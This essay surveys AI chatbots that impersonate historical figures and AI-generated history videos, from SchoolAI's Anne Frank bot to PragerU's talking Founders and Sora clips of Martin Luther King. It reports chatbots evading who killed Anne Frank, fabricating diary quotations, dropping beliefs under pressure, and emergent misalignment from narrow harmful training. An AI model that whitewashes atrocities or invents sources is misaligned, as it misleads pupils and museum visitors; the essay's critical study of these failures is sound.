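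The Utah company SchoolAI runs a platform where teachers create chatbots for their classes. Its staff also made chatbots of historical figures, including Anne Frank, the Jewish girl whose diary describes hiding from the Nazis and who died in the Bergen-Belsen camp at 15. The Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried the Anne Frank bot in January 2025. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the bot avoided holding the Nazis responsible for her death. It suggested learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame" and asked Schönemann how history could help build a more tolerant world.

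Schönemann called the Anne Frank chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and wrote that it violated every premise of Holocaust education. The first charge would apply even to a perfectly accurate bot, since Frank can't consent to one. The second depends on the bot's answers, which the company could change.

SchoolAI responded within days to criticism of its Anne Frank chatbot. Its *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) reports that staff found nothing in the prompts that would directly minimise historical events. They blamed instructions to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of a lesson. When a user asked who had killed Frank, the bot had replied, "I died of illness in a concentration camp", and turned to building a better future. Frank did die of typhus, but the answer leaves out the people who put her in the camp.

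The revised Anne Frank bot gives the place and date of her death and mentions the family's two years in hiding. A bracketed note, outside the persona, then names the Nazi regime. This is an improvement because the program stops speaking as Anne Frank when pupils most need an explanation.

The persona then resumes with "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people". Anne Frank did write that people are good at heart, but she wrote it in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest. No source records whether she still thought so in Bergen-Belsen. The new answer changes a documented sentence into an invented judgment on her own death.

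SchoolAI also promised content warnings, links to reputable sources, guidelines for figures connected with atrocities, and an advisory board that would first decide how AI should represent people. It kept the personas. Teachers who used them told the company that pupils loved the interaction and that the bots were "mostly accurate", though some wanted more detail and direct citations.

The Anne Frank House in Amsterdam had used a more cautious format in 2017. Its Facebook Messenger chatbot offered to tell Anne Frank's story, and its publicity did not invite people to chat with her.

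### Henry Ford's regrets

In 2023, the app Historical Figures Chat offered conversations with chatbot versions of 20,000 people. When Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, asked its Henry Ford about the antisemitic articles he had published, the bot replied that it did not hate Jewish people and deeply regretted the articles. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that other users got equally whitewashed answers from chatbot versions of leading Nazis, which apologised for their crimes.

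The app's Ford answer offered only remorse, which has more basis in fact than it seems to. In 1927, while facing a libel suit, Ford signed a public apology that a Jewish community leader had drafted. In 1938 he accepted a decoration from Nazi Germany. An honest answer would include the apology, the lawsuit and the medal, and let the user judge whether he meant the apology.

Each conversation began with only a general warning that it might not be historically accurate. The bots also accepted false premises. When Cooper asked the Fred Trump bot about playing beer pong with Senator Joseph McCarthy, it described the game.

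### Why the personas go soft

SchoolAI blamed its prompts, and the developer of Historical Figures acknowledged that GPT-3, the language model behind the app, flagged controversial content. Both explanations could be right, but the chatbots' similar answers suggest a common cause in how developers train them.

After a language model learns to continue text, developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers. *If These Walls Could Talk* (Løvlie, 2026) describes the result as a model that is always cheerful and willing to accommodate almost any request. A persona prompt adds a name, a period and a manner of speaking, but the training still affects how the model answers. The chatbot may therefore give Henry Ford the values of a polite assistant from the 2020s.

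Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested part of this explanation. They had language models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models then marked every departure from the character's personality with a penalty from 1 to 5, and a formula produced the score:

*score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of penalties) − 0.1 × (largest penalty) + 0.15 × (number of turns)*

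A character who speaks three times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.45, or 3.15. The average score fell at each step from moral paragons (3.21) to flawed but good characters (3.14), egoists (2.71) and villains (2.62). The total fall of 0.59 is modest, about what a character loses when its worst lapse becomes one point more serious.

Most of the fall came between flawed characters and egoists, which suggests that the models play selfish characters poorly even when those characters aren't cruel. They did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing subtle malice with crude aggression. Training a model to be agreeable can therefore make its historical villains openly aggressive when the real people were charming, as well as making them apologetic.

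These results fit Ford better than Anne Frank, who would count as a moral paragon. The difficulty in her case was probably the subject, since who the murderers were is a less comfortable topic than tolerance, and SchoolAI's instruction to be brief made evasion easier. The study also tested 2025 models on fictional characters, and its judges were language models that may have the same weaknesses they were grading.

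### Writing like someone from 1884

Chatbots can misrepresent old attitudes in ways other than softening them. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 866 questions to test how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. They took the answers from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man.

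Each question comes with a description of the context. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an authentic text of the period, a colonial government report of 1882, but it reflects the opposing view, which credits Macaulay.

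Such questions have many acceptable answers, so the researchers did not simply mark them right or wrong. A judge model compared each answer with real passages and false ones, two at a time. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, converted the wins and losses into strengths. If two answers have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that the first wins is

*a / (a + b)*

An answer three times as strong as another should win 75 percent of the time. The researchers set the scale so that genuine passages averaged 90 out of 100.

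Talkie-1930 is a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1930. A modern model instructed to ignore everything after 1930 can still use later knowledge in its answers. Talkie's training data excluded that knowledge, but this doesn't guarantee that it can hold a conversation.

| Model | Writing in context | Filling in missing text | Error in apparent date (years) | Passes as human period writing |
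|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, conversational version | 32.9 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 35.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.6 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with extra fine-tuning | 53.8 | 38.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 93.0 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

GPT-5.6 scored highest of the models for writing in context, but well below genuine passages, which scored 90. When two models are ten points apart, human readers prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about five percentage points more often than chance. On that scale, they would choose GPT-5.6's answer over Talkie's about 69 percent of the time.

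Talkie did much better on another test, beating every other open model the researchers tried. This test measures how much probability a model assigns to the real answer compared with the false ones. Talkie has learned the patterns of period prose but has difficulty following a question. That weakness matters more to a pupil who wants a conversation than to a linguist.

The best commercial models imitate the style of a period very well. GPT-6 Astra's imitations of writing from a given year usually appear to date from within about four years of it. But when Underwood and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models exaggerated whatever differs most from present-day norms. The models had characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and made women excessively pious. The researchers did not count these cases, so it is unclear how common the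 problem is.

Caricature and softening both treat the present as normal, though they seem like opposite faults. A model that softens Ford removes his differences from a modern reader, while one that caricatures a Victorian woman reduces her to those differences. *Chronologic* asks for types of writer rather than famous individuals, so it can't show which fault a Ford bot would have today.

When the researchers showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside genuine ones, the models rejected their own 71 to 84 percent of the time. A developer could use this ability to improve replies by having a model draft one, criticise it as pastiche and try again, though this would slow the conversation.

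### A Darwin who doesn't believe in the aether

A persona can assert something that the underlying model represents as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model represents its persona's claims as true, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of a period.

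Each persona had a set of 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. Darwin's set included the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. A second set contained false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

The researchers then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. If the model came to believe in the aether while playing Darwin, the score for the statement about the aether should move towards 1.

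They also tested the model's behaviour by making it assert a false belief of the period, then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They asked a separate question to test whether it would use the belief in later reasoning. The table gives the results for Llama after three kinds of additional training.

| Additional training | Movement towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
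|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice, no historical persona | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a more intensive method that trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The last row covers false statements about atrocities and other harmful claims. It shows emergent misalignment, a known side effect in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general.

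After ordinary role-play training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the right person 98 percent of the time, but it gave up most of the person's false beliefs at the first challenge. It defended 65 percent of statements that are still true today, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. It often kept speaking as the character while retracting the belief. Most persona chatbots rely on a written prompt, which was even less effective than this training at maintaining the person's false beliefs under challenge.

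The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Most of the beliefs also concern facts about the world, so the study can't show how firmly a persona would hold on to racial prejudice. But it does suggest why a few sceptical questions might be enough to make a historical bigot recant. The model stops playing the role, which looks to the user like a person changing their mind.

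### Lamarr, Roosevelt and Pelle

An obvious first way to make these chatbots more accurate is to improve the prompt. In 2024 a doctoral researcher built a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star who helped invent a radio technology, for an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. To ground the persona in source material, the bot was given 64 instructions on Lamarr's life, inventions, words and manner, and was restricted to knowledge up to 1951. However, it had no archive to search and relied on GPT-4o mini for everything else.

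The bot departed from its instructions. It placed the film *Ecstasy* in the 1940s, although its prompt gave the correct date of 1933. The prompt also explained that Lamarr's parents had opposed her first marriage because her husband, an arms manufacturer, had links to Mussolini and Hitler. But the bot spoke of a "difficult marriage" and left out Nazism, antisemitism and her Jewish family unless users asked very precisely. SchoolAI's prompts can't explain this evasiveness, which is further evidence that it comes from the model.

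Even with more sources, a chatbot speaking as Hedy Lamarr could misrepresent her. For example, it could faithfully quote her autobiography, which a ghostwriter wrote and she disowned.

The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library has gone much further with "Talk to TR", a life-size digital Roosevelt on an LED wall. Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026), in *The Living Library*, describe how it draws on a curator-reviewed part of a collection of about 300,000 records. Roosevelt died in 1919, so the system has to find a historical parallel when visitors ask about the present:

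1. A visitor asks what he thinks of social media.
2. A language model chooses a related theme from his life, in this case reaching the public directly, and one of 108 prepared stories.
3. The system searches the archive and finds passages on his use of the presidency as a "bully pulpit".
4. A second model writes a reply in his voice, comparing social media with the newspapers of his day.

This avoids anachronism more intelligently than refusing to answer. The bully pulpit is documented, the comparison with social media is at best inferred, and the wording is invented, but a visitor hears all three in the same confident voice. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, found a related danger in answers to Polish textbook questions, where a coherent account that seemed well grounded could contain a single wrong key fact.

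The exhibit attracted nearly 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks, in July 2026. This attendance shows that people want to talk to Roosevelt, but Wang and colleagues ran no controlled study to measure what they learn from him.

Tight restrictions can also make a persona less useful. The National Gallery of Denmark limited its bot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to a curated set of sources. The museum could be confident in the bot's answers, but the bot couldn't say what Carl-Nielsen loved or hated, and a critic found it "profoundly bland". The museum printed cards with questions the bot could answer.

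Maria Padilla Engstrøm, a student of Løvlie, had the same problem at the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, where she gave a voice to a mannequin of a striking worker. Visitors asked about his favourite dish or his pets, and the restricted bot replied that it knew nothing about that. So she gave the bot a novel, Martin Andersen Nexø's *Pelle the Conqueror*, and had it play the main character. Visitors liked hearing one person's story, and Pelle could name a favourite dish without misrepresenting any real person.

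Løvlie argues that mistakes matter less when a chatbot speaks as a fictional character. If Pelle said he loved sushi, visitors would hear a fictional character slip, whereas the same mistake in the museum's own voice would be misinformation. This argument is convincing for personal details but weaker for wages, hours or police conduct, because people visit a museum of working life partly to learn about such things, and Pelle's origin in a novel doesn't stop them from believing what he says. Løvlie's research found that some museum visitors trusted an unreliable emotion detector over their memory of what they had felt. Engstrøm recorded what visitors enjoyed in tests, but nobody has yet compared how many errors visitors picked up from Pelle and from a factual guide.

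### Practice in questioning, and Setsuko's diary

The case for using personas in class is that pupils who would never search an archive may still ask a person a question. They can practise following up, objecting and noticing evasive answers, which a textbook doesn't let them do. SchoolAI's teachers reported that pupils were engaged, but no one in these projects has measured whether pupils became better at questioning sources.

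There is some reason to doubt that questioning a chatbot persona teaches pupils to interpret historical sources. The text of a diary stays the same however often pupils reread it, so they have to work out why the author wrote it. A chatbot that drops its persona's beliefs when someone asks "Are you sure?" teaches pupils that they can get a confession by persisting. The exercise is more promising when pupils compare the chatbot's answers with the real document to find where they differ.

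Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, argues that chatbots threaten to drown out real voices from the past. Sand, a professor of Japanese history at Georgetown University, teaches a diary entry about the Battle of Saipan written in August 1944 by Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl in the Japanese countryside who never visited the island. Setsuko repeats a newspaper report, based on American press coverage, of civilians who had killed themselves, and hopes to become a woman "no weaker" than they were.

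Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written in a diary that is not online. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no verifiable source, but ChatGPT made up quotations and Gemini Pro portrayed Setsuko as a typist on Saipan. Gemini's version began with a line from an unidentified soldier's diary and moved from pride to "profound disillusionment".

The invented Setsuko is easier for a modern reader to like because she sees through the war, while the real girl admired the dead and wanted to be worthy of them. The real entry also shows that her information came from American reporting that Japanese newspapers had reworked. This is one of the main things Sand wants students to learn from the entry, and it is lost when a program assembles a diary from the most common accounts of the battle.

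The test was small, with one question put to three chatbots, and none of them was playing a persona. A system with the diary in its collection could have quoted it correctly. But Sand's concern extends beyond accuracy, because models favour the most typical voices and a persona of an ordinary person will therefore tend to sound like everybody else. This is a better argument against creating a persona like Setsuko than against creating one of Roosevelt, whose letters and speeches survive in enormous numbers.

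### Must a faithful persona voice racism?

Theodore Roosevelt spoke with contempt of Native Americans. A Roosevelt chatbot that answers a question about them by warmly praising diversity misrepresents him as much as a Henry Ford chatbot misrepresents Ford by expressing only regret for his antisemitism. To be historically accurate, a chatbot must therefore disclose such views when they are relevant to the question.

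A chatbot can portray a historical figure's prejudices accurately without composing new expressions of them. A new racist sentence in Henry Ford's voice would be invented evidence about Ford, and someone could share it without the surrounding conversation. It is better to quote the person's documented words, with their date and source. The chatbot can also step out of character to explain what the person did and whom it harmed, as SchoolAI's bracketed note does.

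Løvlie suggests that museums use bots to play a slave-owner defending slavery or a white South African of the 1970s defending apartheid. These characters are types, so no real person is misquoted. Visitors could learn how respectable people made such arguments, which they can't do if the characters always apologise for their views. Chatbots' tendency to caricature is a serious obstacle, though, because a ranting slave-owner would teach visitors that racism is easy to recognise. Curators would need to build the role from actual proslavery writing and check the results against it.

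The best evidence that unsoftened views can be useful comes from an experiment with Talkie-1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with the model and predicted its moral judgements, for example on a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

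Ratings of people from 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants who used Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other group. The gap between ratings of past and present people narrowed more in the Talkie group, by 0.56 standard deviations, a medium effect. Participants who used Talkie also reported reflecting more on their own views.

Participants who used Talkie encountered old prejudices stated without apology and became less nostalgic, but this does not necessarily mean they understood the past better. They also lowered their ratings of people 20 years ago by more than the other group did, although a model trained on text from before 1930 could not have informed them about the 2000s. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, and they warn that the model's answers do not establish what people in 1930 thought.

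The study's setting probably helped. Yakura and colleagues gave participants a moderated interface, told them what the model was, and explained at the end that its answers were not the researchers' views and that the study did not promote them. A museum or a teacher could do the same. The Historical Figures app did much less. It gave one general warning and charged users to talk to its version of Adolf Hitler. A company that earns money from these conversations has little reason to add a debriefing.

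Developers who want a chatbot to maintain a bigot's views under questioning must choose between training and prompting it. Open Character Training made Llama defend old beliefs far more often, but also made it deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Emergent misalignment, though it came from a different kind of training, moved denials of historical atrocities furthest towards "true". For a public exhibit, a safer option is a prompted persona that sometimes abandons its views, supplemented with real quotations that stay the same however hard a visitor presses. Museums should also be able to hold back a reply. The safety checks in "Talk to TR" never delay the speech, which is tolerable when the persona is discussing newspapers but unsuitable when the persona is a slave-owner.

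Victims need different treatment, because inventing words for them has little educational purpose when their own words survive. If a pupil asks an Anne Frank chatbot who killed her, a guide could answer instead, naming the Nazis and the people who helped them. The guide could then show the pupil the diary's last entry, dated 1 August 1944, and explain that the diary ends there because police arrested her three days later.

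## The White House Founders Museum and AI scenes in history films

Scriptwriters choose every word of a film in advance, so their work can be checked before anyone sees it, unlike a persona chatbot's live answers. In June 2025 the White House opened the Founders Museum, an exhibit built on such scripts, in the neighbouring Eisenhower Executive Office Building. Its partner was PragerU, a conservative media organisation (not a university) that the radio host Dennis Prager co-founded in 2009.

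The exhibit has 82 paintings of people and events from the American Revolution, according to an NPR report carried by GBH. It also has more than 40 short AI-generated videos in which historical figures come to life and tell their stories. The paintings include portraits of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence. John Trumbull could not find reliable likenesses of every signer, so some of the 56 portraits are probably guesses.

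Visitors scan a code beside each painting to open a video or an essay. According to The Washington Times (2025), only White House staff, guests and people attending meetings could see the paintings in person, but anyone could download the whole exhibit, and the White House recommended it to schools and community centres. PragerU's donors paid for the exhibit.

The White House first suggested an ordinary display of paintings. Cella (2026) reports in *PragerU Created Exhibit for White House With the Help of Production AI* that PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, insisted on something more engaging because she expected people to walk past a portrait with "a little blurb right next to it". The software improved so fast that PragerU made the first and last videos with completely different tools.

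404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers* quotes the notice at the end of each video. The notice thanks PragerU and the Department of Education and adds that the partnership does not imply government endorsement of PragerU. It does not mention who wrote the speeches or that AI made the portraits talk.

### John Adams, line by line

The best-known video shows John Adams. PragerU's page for it, *Road to Liberty* (2025), has a written biography but gives no sources for what Adams says on screen. Press reports have quoted two lines from the video, which are graded in the table beside two quotations from the biography.

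| Words | Where PragerU uses them | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blunt, stubborn, and the indispensable voice for independence" | Video | Similar judgements by others, and some by Adams | Invented wording |
| "Facts do not care about our feelings" | Video | A similar thought in a speech of 1770 | Modern slogan, at best a loose paraphrase |
| "The Second Day of July 1776, will be the most memorable Epocha" | Biography | His letter to Abigail Adams | Documented |
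| "Jefferson still survives" | Biography | Reports of his last words | Documented as a report |

PBS News Hour's *Why critics are alarmed about the influence of PragerU* (2025) broadcast the first line, in which Adams introduces himself. In a letter of 1822, Adams recalled having called himself "obnoxious, suspected, and unpopular", so "blunt" and "stubborn" are reasonable. "Indispensable" is a biographer's verdict and sounds odd coming from Adams himself.

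The line about facts and feelings comes from the twenty-first century. The commentator Ben Shapiro made "Facts don't care about your feelings" famous, and PragerU itself published a video of his under that title in 2017, according to WBUR's *Inside PragerU’s conservative push into American classrooms* (2026). The AI Adams says "our" feelings, but Gizmodo's *Trump’s New History Exhibit Features Fake Quotes From AI-Generated Founding Fathers* reports that the captions have "your", as in Shapiro's version.

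The line could be called a paraphrase of what Adams said in 1770, when he defended the British soldiers who had shot civilians in the Boston Massacre. "Facts are stubborn things," he told the jury, and no wishes, inclinations or passions could alter the evidence. The National Park Service's *Boston Massacre Trial* prints the passage. The general claim about facts is similar, but the paraphrase leaves out the situation that made it brave. Adams was asking jurors in a town that hated his clients to set aside their own anger, while Shapiro's phrase is a retort to political opponents.

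The genuine line was also in use before Adams said it. Bell (2017), in *How long have facts been stubborn things*, traces the adage to a London periodical of 1717 and finds the governor of Pennsylvania using it in 1764. A careful caption would say that Adams used these words in court in 1770, without implying that he coined them.

Other videos have smaller problems. Samuel Adams recalls that people called him a "troublemaker", a word that Gizmodo dates to four decades after his death. This is a mild anachronism, since any script that modern children can follow will contain some modern words. Unclear attribution is a more serious problem. Oliver Wolcott, a signer from Connecticut, describes how his family melted down a statue of George III: "We took a symbol of tyranny, and turned it into ammunition for liberty." The melting is documented, but the line sounds like a modern speech, and viewers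 cannot tell whether Wolcott wrote it.

RedState's favourable review *The Founders Museum Is an Inspired Addition* (2025) shows how easily a script can be treated as a quotation, even by a reviewer who knows that AI made the video. It refers openly to "AI Martha Washington", but also says that a video "quotes" the signer Francis Lewis as saying "Freedom demands much of us".

### The producers' defence and the historians' complaint

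Streit told NPR that White House experts and PragerU's scholars had worked together on the videos, and that viewers should understand them as "careful interpretations" grounded in letters, speeches and other writings of the period. Museums have long accepted interpretation if the makers disclose it, but the videos' closing notice does not include what Streit told NPR.

Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association complained that the videos mix preserved words with other commentary, and that viewers can't always tell which is which. His colleague William G. Thomas said many historians would support a project on the signers, so they objected to the method. Gillis also worried that a narrow cast of characters would look like the whole history of the Revolution.

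An older PragerU cartoon, which is not one of the AI videos, illustrates the first complaint. Two time-travelling children ask the abolitionist Frederick Douglass why slavery has lasted so long. He replies with a line from his real 1852 speech, that "great streams are not easily turned" from beds they have cut over the centuries. He then tells them that no real movement to abolish slavery existed anywhere before the American founding. WBUR points out that several countries had already abolished it fully or in part. PragerU's Jill Simonian defended the cartoon, saying its writers had used original documents and direct quotations. They had, and the real quotation makes the false claim more convincing because the same character says both.

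A script can also misrepresent someone by making them milder. The historian Karin Wulf told NPR that the exhibit's Mercy Otis Warren, a writer of the Revolution, speaks in bland phrases about patriotism and liberty. The real Warren compared America in 1787 to "a restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" released too early from a parent's authority. Human writers softened her in this script. Chatbots do much the same to historical people, partly because of how developers train them.

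In another PragerU cartoon, Christopher Columbus tells children that being taken as a slave is better than being killed. Streit answered critics that making him condemn slavery would have been "historically inaccurate". This is a good argument against softening historical figures, since a faithful Columbus can't share modern values. But the same standard would require a sharper Warren and a Douglass who did not make excuses for the founders, and a line invented for Columbus would still be undocumented.

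The wish to hold viewers' attention does not excuse the Adams line either, since the original, "Facts are stubborn things," is three words shorter than the slogan that replaced it.

### From the White House to school car parks

In 2026, schools and some states displayed copies of the exhibit, Cella reports, and PragerU began supplying it to embassies. The video series also continued, with an episode on the Boston Massacre in June. Another episode, described in PragerU's *Declaration of Independence*, makes a welcome correction, but it uses invented versions of Thomas Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin to explain that the event it covers did not happen as a famous painting shows it.

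PragerU also helped create the "Freedom Trucks", six mobile museums that use similar talking portraits. The tour began on 21 January at a school in North Carolina, according to Freedom 250 (2026), the organisation that runs it for the White House. Freedom 250 planned to add stops through 2027. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, gave $14 million for the trucks and Freedom 250 added $10 million, according to Reuters' *Trump's 'Freedom Trucks' celebrate US 250th anniversary with 'gift from God' message* (2026). A notice inside one truck states that neither PragerU nor its partner, Hillsdale College, received federal funds. One stop in Massachusetts was cancelled because residents objected.

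In a truck parked at a South Carolina school, an AI George Washington told a reporter, "Our rights are a gift from God, not a favor from kings or courts". 404 Media's *I Visited the ‘Freedom Truck’ to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* describes him on a floor-to-ceiling screen inside a picture frame. Reuters quotes the line with "Thy rights" instead of "Our rights".

Critics objected that this Washington was too religious. A Republican congressman answered that the Declaration of Independence says the Creator endowed people with their rights. The founders did put that idea in writing, but Congress adopted the words from Jefferson's draft while Washington was away commanding the army. The script gives Washington, the most famous figure of the period, an idea from a document that other men wrote.

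The Freedom Train of 1947–49, a predecessor of the trucks, avoided this problem. It carried 127 documents from the National Archives and other artefacts around the country (Bell, 2026, *Touch-screen displays, Revolutionary War artifacts, and A.I. slop*). Visitors could see Washington's own copy of the printed Constitution. The trucks also carry some Revolutionary artefacts, but PragerU's *Freedom Trucks Mobile Museum* lists the AI portraits first among the attractions.

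It is unclear how many pupils have learned from any of this. By February 2026 eleven states had approved PragerU material for schools, though in Alaska, New Hampshire and Utah the partnerships covered only financial literacy. PBS News Hour reported in 2025 that none of the states required teachers to use it. Surveyed history teachers preferred federal archives and museums. Adam Laats, a historian of education, told WBUR that the approved list itself is the danger, because a busy teacher may treat it as proof that someone has checked the material.

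### A tavern in Boston and footage that nobody shot

Film and television producers with no political aim have made similar choices. In January 2026 TIME Studios and Primordial Soup, the film director Darren Aronofsky's AI company, launched *On This Day… 1776*, a series of short films about the year of American independence. Human actors supplied the voices, and AI generated the pictures. Reviewers were mostly hostile and disliked the waxy faces and poor lip movements. Viewers shared a shot of a printed page on which the word "America" was garbled.

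Viewers can tell from garbled lettering that something is wrong. Better software will remove the garbling but leave the invented conversations in place. The title also implies more accuracy than most historical drama does, because "on this day" suggests a calendar of recorded events. A meeting's date may be documented even if there is no record of anything said there.

Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die historische Wahrheit egal ist* ("When historical truth doesn't matter"), describes an AI-generated documentary scene from "Terra X", the history and science brand of the German public broadcaster ZDF. In the scene, set in Boston in December 1773, men in capes and three-cornered hats plot by candlelight at wooden tables and a long bar, and pipe smoke fills the room. Warkus grants that the scene looks plausible. He objects that viewers learn more from such pictures about popular culture than about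 the event, and that producers are satisfied if the result looks "historical" in some general way.

Colonial rebels did meet in taverns, but this criticism would apply even if every object in the scene were accurate, because the scene would suit almost any eighteenth-century conspiracy. It adds atmosphere to the narration but no information about Boston, and viewers may still take the long bar for a researched detail. Roland Meyer suggests in his Inside IT column that producers want such shots because smartphones have accustomed people to seeing pictures of nearly everything that happens, so a past without pictures now feels like a gap.

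A harder case mentioned in the same debate is AI footage of Silke Maier-Witt, a member of the Red Army Faction, the West German terrorist group of the 1970s, in scenes that no camera recorded. Television crews were common in the 1970s, and a documentary about the group would normally include real film of its members. Viewers are more likely to believe an invented shot when it appears among genuine ones.

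### What documentary makers advise

The Archival Producers Alliance, an association of researchers who find and license old footage for films, published guidance on generative AI in 2024. The alliance asks film-makers to start from primary sources, to think hard before altering one, and to remember that a synthetic picture may later circulate as if it were archive material. It does not ask them to avoid the technology.

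Most of the practical advice concerns disclosure, both within the production and to the audience. Film-makers should log the tool, prompt and source material for each AI element, much as they already log licensed footage. This record resembles the paradata that archaeologists keep, and it lets an editor, broadcaster or insurer check months later which shots are synthetic. Film-makers can tell audiences through on-screen text, narration, credits or a distinct visual style. The guidance also covers legal risks and advises particular care when simulating real people, including their voices.

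Under this advice, the tavern shot would need only a label or a drawn style to show viewers that it is an illustration. The Maier-Witt footage would need a label for as long as it is on screen, because some viewers may already have taken it for archive film by the time the credits appear. The Adams video would need more than an "AI-generated" label, which would explain the moving lips but not where the words came from.

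The guidance is voluntary and addresses professionals who usually want to protect the archive, so it has little influence over producers who welcome the confusion.

### Is an actor any different?

One reader replied to Warkus that nothing had changed. He wrote that producers used to film underpaid amateurs for atmosphere and now use software because it is cheaper, and that nobody noticed back then if a hat was a century too modern. He also quoted Warkus's remark that the carelessness of AI ultimately reflects people's carelessness in earlier media.

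This is largely right about errors. A rented costume can be as inaccurate as a generated one, and actors also spread false quotations. The musical *1776* made Adams famous as "obnoxious and disliked", a rewording of his letter that many people now take for his own phrase. Official commemoration has rarely been rigorous either. The historian Seth Cotlar reminded 404 Media of the "Bicentennial Minutes" of the 1970s, short television films that a critic at the time found almost meaningless.

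The comparison fails because viewers can recognize an actor's face. When Paul Giamatti plays Adams in HBO's 2008 series, viewers see Giamatti and know throughout that they are watching a performance. The White House video instead animates a portrait of Adams. The portrait is historical evidence but the speech is scripted, and combining them makes the speech seem like evidence too. An actor would look less like Adams and would therefore be less misleading. Similarly, an actress could play Maier-Witt without adding false pictures of her to the record alongside the real ones.

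Re-enactment also involves more people who can object. A costume designer has to choose a hat, and an actor may ask whether Adams really said a line. A producer using an AI generator can get a whole tavern scene without anyone having thought about the hats. The producer can still hire a historian to check the result, and a small company that did so could show a crowded street more accurately than it could afford to film one. AI scenes therefore need not be worse than re-enactments, but they make it easier to skip the steps where people used to notice mistakes.

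An official or educational setting raises the standard, though not in every respect. A government may celebrate its founders, and neither a patriotic tone nor a gloomy one is a factual error. But the White House's name encourages people to believe that someone has checked the words, and pupils can't choose another programme. The administration also accepted the importance of accuracy that same summer, when it ordered federal agencies to favour accuracy in the language models they buy. A fair minimum would be to let viewers find out which of the words attributed to real people are genuine.

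Marking which lines in the videos are documented would take little work. Most of the neighbouring videos listed on The White House's *John Adams* (2025) page last about two minutes, or some 300 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and a historian could annotate a script of that length in an afternoon. Documented lines could appear on screen in quotation marks with a date, and the rest without them. A teacher could then ask a class why the writers added the other lines, and the trucks could show the marked versions at the stops still planned for 2027.

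## Martin Luther King in Sora: satire, artistic licence and the family's wishes

The Founders Museum's scripts came from a known organisation with a known sponsor. A few months after the exhibit opened, OpenAI let anyone with an invitation make videos of dead people speaking. Its Sora 2 model, announced on 30 September 2025 in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), turned a few lines of text into a realistic video with dialogue and sound effects, which people could share in the Sora app.

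New users of the Sora app recorded their own face and voice and could decide whether others might make videos of them, but nobody had that control on behalf of the dead. WYSU's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others. OpenAI knew of the general danger at launch, when its *Sora 2 System Card* listed the nonconsensual use of people's likenesses and misleading videos among the risks.

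Martin Luther King became a favourite subject of Sora clips. Some showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* mentions one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

His daughter Bernice King, who runs the King Center in Atlanta, asked people on 7 October to "please stop". *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes her later statement that many of the depictions "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness". Martin Luther King had been dead for 57 years when OpenAI first offered an opt-out to the estates of "recently deceased" public figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* notes that the company had not defined the phrase.

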